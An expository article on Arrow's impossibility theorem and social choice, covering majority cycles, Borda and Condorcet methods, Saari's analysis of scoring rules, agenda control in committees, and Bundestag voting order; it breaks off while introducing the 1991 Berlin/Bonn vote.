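# Arrow's impossibility theorem and how voting procedures shape collective choices

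## Turning many rankings into one decision

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950. He proved that when a group has three or more options, no procedure based only on its members' rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. The options can be almost anything, including candidates for office, policies, public projects, or the distributions of goods and labour that interested Arrow as an economist.

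Each voter ranks all the options from best to worst. Rankings are transitive, so someone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Arrow also allowed ties, but the classic examples don't use them. A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings, and a procedure, or rule, is a method that turns every possible profile into a group ranking or a winner. Without ties, three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A group that adopts its procedure before anyone votes needs one that gives a result for all of them.

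Often a group only wants a winner. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow asked for a whole ranking, because a community has to choose repeatedly and some options may be unavailable on a given occasion. With a ranking, the community can choose the highest-ranked option available.

### The usual procedures

One old example is enough to illustrate all the standard definitions. Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, a memoir from the 1780s, imagined 21 electors who rank three candidates like this:

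| Electors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Under pairwise majority, one option beats another if more voters rank it higher. Thirteen electors rank C above A and eight rank A above C, so C beats A. C also beats B by 13 to 8. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option by pairwise majority.

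A scoring rule gives fixed points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. Plurality is the scoring rule that counts only first places, and it elects A with 8, against 7 for B and 6 for C. The Borda count is a scoring rule that lowers the points by equal steps from first place to last, so with three options the places earn 2, 1 and 0 points. C wins the Borda count with 26 points, against 21 for B and 16 for A.

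Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice, until one option holds a majority. C is eliminated first, all six of its ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the Hare rule, the alternative vote and ranked-choice voting as other names for this procedure.

### Why two options cause no trouble

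With two options all of these procedures agree, since each reduces to counting which option more people prefer. The mathematician Kenneth May showed that this agreement is no accident. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

- It gives exactly one result (a win for either side, or a tie) for every combination of votes, including votes of indifference.
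- It treats voters equally, so that two voters who swap ballots leave the result unchanged.
- It treats options equally, so that if every voter switches sides the result switches too.
- It responds to changes of vote. If an option is ahead or level and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the short proof in three steps. Because voters count equally, the result can depend only on how many favour x, how many favour y and how many are indifferent. Suppose x and y have the same number of supporters, but the rule picks x. If everyone switches sides, equal treatment of options forces the rule to pick y. But the totals have not changed, so the rule must still pick x. This is a contradiction, so with equal support the result must be a tie.

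If x leads by one vote, making one of its supporters indifferent would level the sides and produce a tie. When that voter returns to supporting x, the fourth condition breaks the tie in favour of x. The same step shows that x wins with a lead of two, and so on for larger leads. Because the rule treats the options equally, y also wins whenever it leads.

None of the four conditions is redundant, because dropping any one of them allows another rule. If one voter gets a double vote, only equality among voters fails. If x needs two thirds of the vote to win, only equality between options fails. People sometimes want that inequality, as when a jury presumes innocence and so does not treat its two verdicts alike. If either option needs a unanimous vote to win and every other result is a tie, the rule stops responding to single changes of vote.

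May thought the result extended to more than two options, reasoning that a group's whole pattern of choice can be built from its preferences within each pair. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive. Otherwise they need not determine any choice from the full list. He added that with more than two options, plurality and adding up ranks also satisfy May's conditions, so the conditions no longer single out one rule.

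### What goes wrong at three

Pairwise choices can indeed fail to be transitive, and three voters are enough to show it. Let the first rank the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then count each pair:

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first-named option | Voters who prefer the other | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 and 3 | 2 | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B against C | 1 and 2 | 3 | B, by 2 to 1 |
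| C against A | 2 and 3 | 1 | C, by 2 to 1 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, forming a cycle. Each voter has an orderly ranking, but the group has no ranking and no Condorcet winner. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. The same cycle can occur in a large electorate. If a third of a nation held each voter's ranking, each of the three majorities would be two thirds of the population.

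A scoring rule does not cycle on this profile, because point totals can always be ordered. It produces a three-way tie, because each option has one first place, one second and one third. Any procedure that treats voters and options equally has to declare a tie here, since nothing in the profile distinguishes one option from another. A tie is a legitimate group ranking, but it disregards all three two-to-one majorities, and any strict ranking of the three options has to overrule at least one of them.

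Of the 216 profiles that three voters can produce when they rank three options, only 12 contain a cycle. Arrow claimed only that some combinations of preferences cause the paradox, and that nobody can rule those out in advance without assuming something about what people want. He believed there was an example in the proposals for federal aid to education then before Congress, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

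### From Borda to Arrow

The French Academy of Sciences elected its own members, so its mathematicians had a practical reason to think about voting. One of them, Jean-Charles de Borda, complained to his colleagues that plurality voting could elect the candidate most electors liked least. In his example, 13 of 21 electors rank A last, but A wins because B and C split those 13 votes. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

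Borda's remedy was the count that now bears his name. He spaced the points equally because, if an elector ranks the candidates A, B, C, nobody has grounds for saying that B stands closer to A than to C. He also worked out when the plurality result is safe. With two candidates it always is, but with three the winner needs more than two thirds of the first places. That threshold takes his own method as the standard, which not everyone would accept. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the Borda count gives B seven points and A six, although a majority puts A first.

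The dates commonly given for Borda's memoir are unreliable. According to a footnote in the memoir, it was first read in June 1770, but Barnett reports in *The French Connection* that no archival trace of that reading has turned up. Borda did read a paper on 21 July 1784, a week after the Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, had announced a book touching on the same subject. Condorcet then placed Borda's paper in the Academy's volume for 1781, which was still in preparation and came out in 1784. The historian Éric Brian notes that some later writers have imagined a dialogue or even a controversy between the two men, but the surviving evidence is one-sided.

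In a book published in 1785, Condorcet shared Borda's objection to plurality but rejected his solution. He gave an example with 81 voters in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21, yet the Borda count elects B. Changing the points does not help, because A and B each come last on 11 ballots, but B comes first on 39 and A on only 31. B therefore finishes ahead of A under any scoring rule that values a first place above a second. Condorcet wanted to elect the candidate who beats every other candidate in pairwise comparisons, but he found that there may be no such candidate. In his example with 60 voters, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. He advised setting aside the weakest majority, here A over B, which leaves B the winner. His instructions for more than three candidates are so obscure that scholars still argue over what he meant.

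The subject was then forgotten more than once. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered much of it in the nineteenth century, and the Scottish economist Duncan Black drew attention back to the older writings in the twentieth. All of these writers studied how particular procedures behaved.

Arrow knew of two quite different methods that could produce inconsistent rankings. One was majority voting, and the other was an economic test that Nicholas Kaldor had proposed. Under Kaldor's test, state x is better than state y if the gainers under x could compensate the losers and leave everybody better off. Tibor Scitovsky had shown that this test can rank x above y and y above x at once. Arrow wrote down conditions that any acceptable method should meet and asked which methods, if any, could meet them all, instead of trying a third method. He developed the argument at book length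 in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

### What a ranking leaves out

Arrow's question concerns procedures that use only voters' rankings. Rankings are ordinal, meaning that they give the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. A ballot that reads A, B, C might come from a voter who loves A and dislikes the other two intensely, or from one who barely distinguishes among the three, and the procedure must treat both ballots alike. Borda's points do not measure strength of preference either, because he assigned them by convention.

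Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. In his 1951 book he wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual", meaning how far an outcome satisfies that person, to the utility of another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, the objection stands even if each person's strengths of preference are real and measurable. Suppose two voters each place A one unit above B, and a third places B three units above A. Added together, these numbers put B ahead by 3 to 2. If the third voter's satisfaction is instead recorded in units three times as large, the gap of three becomes one and A wins by 2 to 1, though nobody's preferences have changed. Adding the numbers requires a common unit for different people's satisfaction, and Arrow saw no meaningful way to set one.

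Most economists of Arrow's time shared this view. The economist Amartya Sen, however, took the theorem as evidence that rankings alone give too little information for good social choices. He argued that a planner ranking policies by the welfare they bring can justifiably compare how well off different people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats the restriction to rankings as more plausible for voting than for judgements of welfare.

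## One set of eleven ballots with three different winners

Borda's 21 electors produced three different winners, but under three procedures that work in quite different ways. Scoring rules can disagree just as badly among themselves, although they differ only in the points they give for each place. The mathematician Donald Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, illustrated this with a university department whose eleven members must choose a chair from three candidates:

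| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A wins with 5 first places, ahead of C with 4 and B with 2. If each member votes for two candidates instead, B wins with 9 votes, ahead of C with 8 and A with 5, which reverses the plurality order. The Borda count elects C with 12 points, against 11 for B and 10 for A.

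In pairwise majority votes, C beats both A and B by 6 to 5 and is therefore the Condorcet winner. B also beats A by 6 to 5, so A, the plurality winner, loses to both of the others. Five members put A first and the other six put A last. A leads on first places only because those six split theirs between B and C. Instant runoff avoids this problem by removing B, whose two ballots pass to C, and C then beats A.

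### Changing the value of second place

If first place earns 1 point and third place earns nothing, the three scoring rules differ only in what second place is worth. It is worth 0 under plurality, 1 when everyone votes for two, and 1/2 under the Borda count, whose 2, 1 and 0 points are halved. Every other scoring rule for three candidates can be rescaled to this form. For example, subtracting 1 from points of 5, 3 and 1 gives 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1, 1/2 and 0, which is the Borda count again. Neither step changes the order of finish, because the subtraction takes the same number of points from every candidate and the division shrinks every total in the same proportion.

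Call the value of second place s, a number from 0 to 1. A has five first places and no second places, B has two and seven, and C has four of each. The totals are:

- A = 5
- B = 2 + 7s
- C = 4 + 4s

As s rises, A stays put, C gains steadily and B gains faster. C draws level with A when 4 + 4s = 5, which gives s = 1/4. B draws level with A when 2 + 7s = 5, at s = 3/7, and with C when 2 + 7s = 4 + 4s, at s = 2/3. These three crossing points separate four strict rankings:

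| Value of second place (s) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | A, C, B |
| Exactly 1/4 | A and C tie, then B |
| Between 1/4 and 3/7 | C, A, B |
| Exactly 3/7 | C, then A and B tie |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | C, B, A |
| Exactly 2/3 | B and C tie, then A |
| Above 2/3 | B, C, A |

A department that awarded 5, 1 and 0 points would appoint A. With 4, 2 and 0 it would appoint C, and with 4, 3 and 0 it would appoint B.

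As s varies, these ballots produce four strict rankings, the most possible with three options. Each option's total is a straight line in s, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so the three pairs of options allow at most three crossings and therefore four strict rankings. The two missing rankings are those that put C last. C has four of the eleven first places and four of the eleven second places, more than a third of each, so its total is above the average for every s.

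### How the disagreement grows with more options

With more options, there are more weights to vary. In *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, Saari (1991) developed a geometric theory of the rankings that a single profile can produce as the weights change. With n options, a profile can produce at most (n − 1) × (n − 1)! strict rankings, where (n − 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n − 1, and some profiles reach this limit.

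| Options | Strict rankings that exist | Most that one profile can yield |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 96 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,265,920 |

*Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Anderson, Camara and Pike, 2019) gives an elementary proof of the limit. For any profile, there are fixed numbers, one for each option, that are not all zero but add up to zero, such that the sum of each option's total times its number is never negative, whatever the weights. Any ranking that would force this sum below zero is therefore impossible. For the eleven ballots, the numbers are −1 for A, −1 for B and 2 for C, because twice C's total minus the other two totals is 1 + s.

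The n options can be arranged around a circle in (n − 1)! ways. Each circle gives an impossible ranking when read from a suitable starting point, so at least (n − 1)! of the n! rankings are impossible. With three options, there are two circles. The circle A, B, C gives the impossible ranking A, B, C when read from A, and the circle A, C, B gives the impossible ranking B, A, C when read from B.

Saari (1999) gives a much larger number for ten candidates, writing in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* that one profile can generate over 84 million election rankings. Ten candidates have only 3,628,800 strict rankings, so his figure must include rankings with ties, which raise the number of possible rankings to 102,247,563. Including ties also raises the count in the department's election, from four to seven.

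Four options are enough for each to win under a different procedure. Colgate University's *Profile or Procedure*, a set of course slides, gives an example with nine ballots: two rank the options ABCD, two ADCB, two CBDA, and three DBCA. Plurality elects A. If each voter votes for their top two options, B wins despite having no first places. If they vote for their top three, the winner is C, which nobody ranks last. The Borda count elects D, which also beats each of the others by 5 to 4 in head-to-head votes.

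Anyone who knows the ballots can work backwards from a preferred winner to suitable weights. Every scoring rule is a mixture of "vote for one", "vote for two" and so on, so it is enough to know how many voters place each option in their top one, top two and top three. In an example from Anderson and colleagues with 38 voters, relabelled here with letters, the numbers are:

| Option | In the top one | In the top two | In the top three |
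|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 31 |
| C | 0 | 31 | 38 |
| D | 17 | 17 | 25 |

Plurality uses only the first column and elects D. The Borda count adds all three columns and elects C, who came last under plurality. Counting the first column three times and the others once amounts to giving 5, 2, 1 and 0 points, and it elects B by 95 to 93. A trails B in every column, so no weights can make A the winner. An official who chose the weights after seeing the ballots could make B, C or D win, which is a good reason to fix the weights beforehand.

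### How often the weights matter

These examples were built to disagree, and a limit on what can happen says nothing about how often it does. Saari and Tataru (1999), in *The likelihood of dubious election outcomes*, estimated the frequency for three candidates. They let the number of voters grow without limit and assumed that voters choose nearly independently of one another, with the same finite variance. On average, their electorate divides equally among the six possible rankings, so no candidate has a built-in lead. The probabilities, as Saari later reported them, were:

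| Different results from one profile, ties included | Pairs that change order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31% |
| 3 | One | 44% |
| 5 | Two | 19% |
| 7 | All three | 6% |

The weights therefore affect the ranking in 69% of such elections. The department's ballots, with seven results, belong to the rarest group.

The 69% covers any change in the ranking, including a swap between second and third place. *Puzzle 46*, a page from campaigners for range voting (in which voters give each option a score), disputes the estimate using a simulation. It finds that plurality and voting for two elect different winners in 47% of random three-candidate elections, and cites work by William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley that gave the same answer. The two figures are compatible because the 47% counts only changes of winner. An option that wins at both s = 0 and s = 1 also wins everywhere in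 between, since each option's total changes linearly with s. So all scoring rules pick the same winner in about 53% of these elections, but give the same full ranking in only 31%.

Both figures depend on the even split. If one candidate has a comfortable lead, changing the weights will often leave the winner in place. For example, in *An Analysis of the Styrian Parliamentary Elections in 2015 and 2019*, Klamler (2024) applied eight voting methods to exit polls from the Austrian state of Styria and found that the same party came first under all of them in 2015. Saari conjectured that in a close contest with more than five candidates, the ranking will almost certainly change.

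### When a losing candidate withdraws

The weights can stay the same and the order can still collapse if the list of candidates changes. In another of Saari's examples, a department of 30 wants to hire one of four applicants:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | A | C | D | B |
| 5 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |
| 5 | C | D | B | A |
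| 2 | C | B | D | A |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |
| 2 | D | B | C | A |

The department uses plurality, which gives A 9 votes, B 8, C 7 and D 6. Just before it can make A an offer, C calls to say she has taken a job elsewhere. Since C came third, few departments would bother to vote again. But among the remaining candidates, two of C's seven supporters prefer B and five prefer D. A new vote gives D 11, B 10 and A 9, the reverse of their earlier order.

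The same thing happens whichever applicant leaves. Without A, the order is D, C, B; without B, it is D, C, A; and without D, it is C, B, A. So B, C and D are all spoilers, meaning losing candidates whose presence changes who wins.

Pairwise majority produces a much clearer result here than plurality. D beats A by 21 to 9, B by 20 to 10 and C by 17 to 13. A also loses to B and C by 21 to 9. The Borda count ranks the four D, C, B, A, with 58, 54, 41 and 27 points, and the order of the other three stays the same when C leaves.

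### Saari's case for the Borda count

The Borda count does well in this example because an option's Borda total is the sum of its votes in all the pairwise contests. With three options, a voter's first choice earns 2 points and ranks above two others, the second earns 1 point and ranks above one, and the last earns 0 points and ranks above none. In the department of eleven, C gets 6 + 6 = 12, B gets 6 + 5 = 11, and A gets 5 + 5 = 10.

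Given this link, the three Borda totals average 11, because each of the three pairwise contests has 11 votes. An option that loses both its contests gets less than half the votes in each, so its total is below average and it cannot come first. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each of its contests, so its total is above average and it cannot come last. The same reasoning works for any number of voters and options.

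No other scoring rule offers this protection. With three options, each of the three pairs has three possible outcomes, including a tie, and there are 13 possible rankings of all three, counting ties, which makes 351 combinations of results. Saari proved that, for any weights other than Borda's, every one of the 351 occurs with some profile, including those in which the winner loses to everyone else head to head. He also proved that, for any number of options, every inconsistency between sets of options that can occur under the Borda count can also occur under any other weights. With seven options, plurality allows astronomically more combinations than the Borda count, but this doesn't measure how often they would occur in practice.

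His explanation starts from voters who cancel each other out. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, C, B and another ranks them B, C, A. They disagree about every pair, so one would expect their ballots to produce a tie. With the weights 1, s and 0, A and B each receive 1 point and C receives 2s, so the result is a tie only if s = 1/2. Because both voters rank C in the middle, it falls behind A and B under plurality (s = 0) and moves ahead of them under voting for two (s = 1).

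Saari built the department's eleven ballots from such pairs. He began with one voter who ranks the candidates C, B, A. He then added two pairs of voters with the opposed rankings A, C, B and B, C, A, and three pairs with A, B, C and C, B, A. The ten added voters tie every pairwise contest, so the original voter decides each one by 6 to 5. The Borda count also returns that voter's ranking. The scoring rules disagree only because of the ten added voters, whose opposed rankings ought to cancel.

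That argument makes a strong case for the Borda count over other scoring rules. Saari also preferred the Borda count to electing the Condorcet winner. To support this, he relied on the three-voter cycle A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B, which every scoring rule treats as a tie. He argued that these votes should also cancel, but under pairwise majority they add one vote each to A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A.

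This step reverses the majority result between A and B in Condorcet's own example with 81 voters, where A is the Condorcet winner but B wins the Borda count. The ballots are 30 for A, B, C; 1 for A, C, B; 29 for B, A, C; 10 for B, C, A; 10 for C, A, B; and 1 for C, B, A. Removing ten sets of the cycle just described and one set of the reverse cycle (A, C, B; C, B, A; B, A, C) leaves 20 ballots for A, B, C and 28 for B, A, C, so B leads A by 28 to 20. Saari concluded that the example, which people had cited against the Borda count for two centuries, supports it.

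He also gave a reason for distrusting the pairwise result. Three voters with incoherent preferences can produce the same pairwise totals as the three coherent voters in the cycle. If two of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third prefers the opposite in every pair, the totals are again 2 to 1 in each contest. In Saari's view, pairwise counting therefore discards the information that real voters have orderly rankings. He attributed Arrow's theorem to the same loss of information.

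### Replies to Saari

A defender of the Condorcet winner can reject the cancellation. In the three-voter cycle, two voters prefer A to B, which nobody would call a tie if A and B were the only candidates. Likewise, 41 of Condorcet's 81 voters prefer A to B. C loses heavily to both, yet B wins the Borda count, with 109 points to A's 101, only because C is running, and A would win if C withdrew.

So the Borda count has spoilers too. Saari accepted that its results can change when a candidate leaves, and traced every such inconsistency to cyclic groups of ballots. He considered the ranking of the full list the better guide because these groups cancel out there. Someone who thinks that a choice between A and B should depend only on how voters compare A and B will conclude the opposite. The mathematics shows that the two views differ over whether cyclic groups should cancel out, but it doesn't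 establish which view is right.

Campaigners for range voting object that symmetry does not single out the Borda count. *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements* points out that range voting respects the same symmetries, so two ballots with exactly opposite scores also cancel. This is a good reply to any claim that the Borda count is the only fair method, but a weaker one to Saari's comparison of scoring rules, because range voting asks voters for more information than a ranking contains.

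His case also assumes sincere ballots, but some members of the department of eleven can gain by misreporting their preferences. Three members rank the candidates A, B, C, so the Borda winner, C, is their last choice. If two of them falsely put B above A, B rises to 13 points while C stays at 12, and they get their second choice instead of their last. This doesn't affect C's pairwise contests, and C still beats each rival by 6 to 5. Plurality has a similar weakness on these ballots, since the two members who rank B first can stop A from winning by voting for C.

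Later work is divided on the Borda count. The economist Eric Maskin derived it from a weaker version of one of Arrow's conditions, while critics object that someone can sway its result by adding near-copies of an option. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* evaluated several versions of the Borda count, among other methods, on some 2,000 political elections and judged instant runoff and Condorcet methods the best performers.

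## A flying club whose agenda decided its purchase

Committees and parliaments seldom collect full rankings. They usually hold a series of votes between two alternatives, and whoever writes the agenda decides what each vote is about. This gives the agenda setter most power when majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the group votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third:

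| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option introduced last always wins because the first vote removes the only option that could have beaten it, so a chair can make C win by introducing it last.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the order of these pairwise votes makes no difference, since that option wins whenever it enters. But order can matter when an agenda puts one option against all the rest together. In the department of eleven from the previous section, five members put A first, four C and two B. Suppose the chair asks for a yes or no on one candidate at a time, and members say yes only to their favourite among those remaining. If the chair asks about C first, C loses by 7 to 4, despite being the Condorcet winner, and B then beats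 A by 6 to 5. If the chair starts with A or B instead, C gets the job, so a chair who favours B should begin with C.

### The club and its fleet

The lawyer Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott tried out this kind of influence on a club they both belonged to. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe a large flying club about to vote on the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda and designed it to lead to the fleet they wanted, which the club chose. They told the story in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977).

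The club needed some agenda because even 300 fleets make 44,850 pairs, far too many to vote on in one meeting. A practical alternative is to vote on a short series of questions, each of which divides the remaining fleets into two groups and eliminates one group. A fleet can then be eliminated early because of the others in its group, without ever being compared directly with the eventual winner.

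To design such an agenda, Levine and Plott had to predict how people vote between groups of options. Their model allowed for three kinds of voter. One votes for the group that contains their favourite, another votes against the group that contains their least favourite, and a third picks the group with the higher average value. These rules can conflict. Suppose a member values four fleets at 10, 6, 5 and 0, and must choose between a group containing the first and last and a group containing the middle two. The first kind of voter picks the group with the 10. The second picks the other group to avoid the 0, and the third does too because its average is 5.5 rather than 5. None of these voters considers what the next question will be.

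The agenda's success in the club might have been luck, because the same fleet could have won under other agendas. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory experiments in which they paid participants according to the option their group chose. This let them set the preferences that they could only estimate in the club. They concluded from the results that the club's decision was not due to chance, but that the principles behind their model needed improvement. So an agenda can influence a decision even when its designer has an imperfect theory of how people vote.

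The experiments also severely restricted conversation, which probably increased the agenda's influence. In the department of eleven, the two members who rank the candidates A, C, B could save C by voting yes at once. In open discussion they might learn that B would otherwise win, and then they would want to do this. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), by Linda Cohen, Levine and Plott, reports a later experiment with freer discussion, in which the agenda was still a predominant influence on the outcome.

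### From any point to any other

The club chose from a long but finite list of fleets. The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied options that can vary continuously in two or more respects, such as the levels of two taxes or a position on a map. With such options, an agenda setter who holds enough successive votes can lead a group to choose almost any of them.

Three voters are enough to show how. Suppose three members are choosing a site for a hangar, and each wants it as close to home as possible. On a map marked in kilometres, the first lives at (0, 0), the second at (10, 0) and the third at (0, 10). The current plan is to build at (3, 3), and the chair proposes three changes in turn:

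| Site | Distance from first member | From second | From third | Who prefers it to the site before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (3, −2) | 3.6 | 7.3 | 12.4 | First and second |
| (−2, −2) | 2.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 | First and third |
| (11, 11) | 15.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 | Second and third |

Every change wins by two votes to one, yet the hangar ends up further from all three members than it was at the start.

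The chair finds these sites by drawing a line through two members' homes and reflecting the current site in it. The mirror image is as far from those two homes as the current site is, so a point slightly closer to the line suits both members better. The chair then does the same with another pair. Because the three lines don't meet at one point, the reflections move the site steadily outwards. Three more votes take it to (19, 19), and every further round of three adds 8 to both coordinates. Eventually the site is so remote that any place the chair likes is closer to everyone, and one last vote moves it there.

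McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved this for any number of voters who prefer options closer to their ideal point. Unless there is a point that no other can beat, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. On a single line, such as a scale from left to right, the median voter's ideal point beats every other, so no chain can start from it. In two dimensions, a point is unbeatable only if it lies on every line that has at least half the voters' ideal points on each side, counting those on the line itself. This requires a rare symmetry, which a small change in one voter's ideal point can destroy.

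The result also holds when preferences aren't measured by distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) assumes only that preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. It shows that, in general, virtually all points then belong to the same cycle. An agenda can therefore reach almost any point, including points like (11, 11) that are worse for every voter than some alternative. William Riker later drew on such results for his pessimistic conclusions about democracy.

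The theorem, however, assumes that the agenda setter knows everyone's preferences, makes all the proposals, can propose any point and can hold as many votes as necessary. Real committees have limited time, and Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* why that matters. Their argument uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line dividing the voters evenly in the sense just described. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to control the result through the agenda.

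For the hangar, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by the three homes, and its radius is about 2.9 km. No single vote can move the site more than twice that radius further from the circle's centre. Moving it from (3, 3) to a site 100 km from the centre would take at least 18 votes, but moving it back would take only one. Feld and colleagues therefore expected plausible agendas to end near the middle. McKelvey's theorem describes what a chair could do with unlimited time, and a chair could do much less in one evening.

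### Voters who look ahead

McKelvey's voters also treat every vote as if it were the last. The second member of the hangar group votes for (3, −2) to bring the site 300 metres closer, and two votes later the site is 11 km away. If all three members had known the agenda would end at (11, 11), they would have rejected the first change.

Looking ahead changes the result in the three-option cycle too. Suppose the group votes on A against B and the winner then faces C. Everyone can work out that A would lose to C and B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Two of the three voters prefer B. One of them ranks the options A, B, C, so she has to vote against A, her favourite, for B to win instead of C, her last choice.

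This limits the chair's power without removing it. Moldovanu (2019), in *Abstimmungen im Bundestag und in der Weimarer Republik*, sums up the standard result for voters who look ahead and know one another's preferences. They choose the Condorcet winner, if there is one, whatever the order of votes. Otherwise they choose an option in the cycle, and the order can determine which one. In the three-option case, a chair who wants B would put A against B first and save C for last, rather than saving B for last as they would with short-sighted voters.

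An agenda's influence also depends on its form. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) notes that earlier theory had found the agenda setter almost a dictator over sincere voters but much weaker against strategic ones. That theory considered only agendas in which voters choose between two options at a time and the winner goes on to the next vote, but many agendas in the US Congress take other forms. When the analysis includes all the forms allowed by common parliamentary practice, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

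A setter who makes proposals as the meeting goes along may have even more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who adapts each proposal to whatever policy the previous votes have left in place. Although the voters look ahead and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy. The result requires, roughly, that for any policy other than her favourite, there is a change that both she and a majority would like. This condition holds in many problems that involve dividing money or choosing a point in space.

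Foresight may not protect the voters. Suppose, for example, that a setter and two members, B and C, are to share $12 by majority vote, with two votes left. Under the current division the setter gets $2, B gets $4 and C gets $6. If the first proposal fails, the setter will use the last vote to offer B slightly more than $4, leave C with nothing and keep almost $8. C foresees this, so she accepts a first proposal that gives B two cents, C one cent and the setter everything else. In the last vote, the setter gives C a second cent and takes B's two, so C ends up with two cents instead of $6 even though she voted rationally both times.

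### Extremes first

No legislature gives its chair quite this much freedom, and some have rules that restrict the order of votes. Moldovanu writes that the German parliament, the Bundestag, votes on proposals one at a time and stops as soon as one gets a majority. Most parliaments in continental Europe do the same, while those in English-speaking countries usually put proposals against each other in pairs. A council of senior members sets the Bundestag's agenda and by custom puts the most extreme proposals first. The earliest known use of such a rule was in Bavarian courts. When judges disagreed about a prison sentence, they voted on the longest term first and worked down until one won a majority.

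Voting on the extreme proposals first protects the middle one. Suppose all voters place the proposals on one line and like each one less the further it lies from their favourite. If the middle proposal comes first, both wings vote against it because each still hopes for something better. If the extremes come first and fail, their supporters vote for the closest remaining proposal. Moldovanu and Andreas Kleiner proved that, under these conditions, the Condorcet winner always wins when voting starts from the extremes. Members also have no reason to vote insincerely if the others vote sincerely, even if they know nothing about one another's preferences.

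The Bundestag's 2008 votes on stem cell research fit this theory closely. Members were free to vote by conscience on four proposals: to ban the research, to keep the existing limit of 40 imported cell lines, to allow about 500, or to remove all limits. They rejected the last of these by 445 to 126 and the ban by 441 to 188, and then approved the 500 lines by 345 to 228. Of the 546 members whose full voting pattern Moldovanu analysed, 539 voted as sincere members would. Their votes also reveal their favourites:

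| Favourite proposal | Members |
|---|---|
| Ban | 115 |
| 40 lines | 97 |
| 500 lines | 211 |
| No limit | 116 |

The middle member of this group favours 500 lines, which makes that proposal the Condorcet winner if preferences lie on a single scale. But only 211 of the 539 members ranked it first. If the Bundestag had started with that proposal and members had still voted sincerely, it would have lost 328 to 211.

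Votes are not always such a good guide to preferences. In 1919 the Weimar National Assembly chose between flags, and conservatives wanted the old imperial black, white and red. When that proposal failed, their best remaining option was a compromise that kept those colours for the merchant fleet. Yet almost all members of the two right-wing parties voted against the compromise, which passed by 211 to 90. Moldovanu admits that his model can't explain this, and suggests that they wanted to show the public that they rejected any compromise. Their votes alone would suggest that they preferred the republic's black, red and gold to the compromise, when it was actually their second-least favourite option.

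### Berlin against Bonn

When the Bundestag chose its seat in 1991, it didn't start with the extreme options. The treaty that reunited Germany had made Berlin the capital but left open where parliament and government would sit. According to Bode's *Die Hauptstadtfrage*, party leaders and the heads of the main constitutional bodies agreed on a voting procedure that April. One side wanted to keep both institutions in Bonn, and the other wanted to move them to Berlin. As a compromise, *Konsensantrag Berlin/Bonn* (Geißler, Laufs and colleagues, 1991) proposed moving parliament to Berlin and leaving the government in Bonn.

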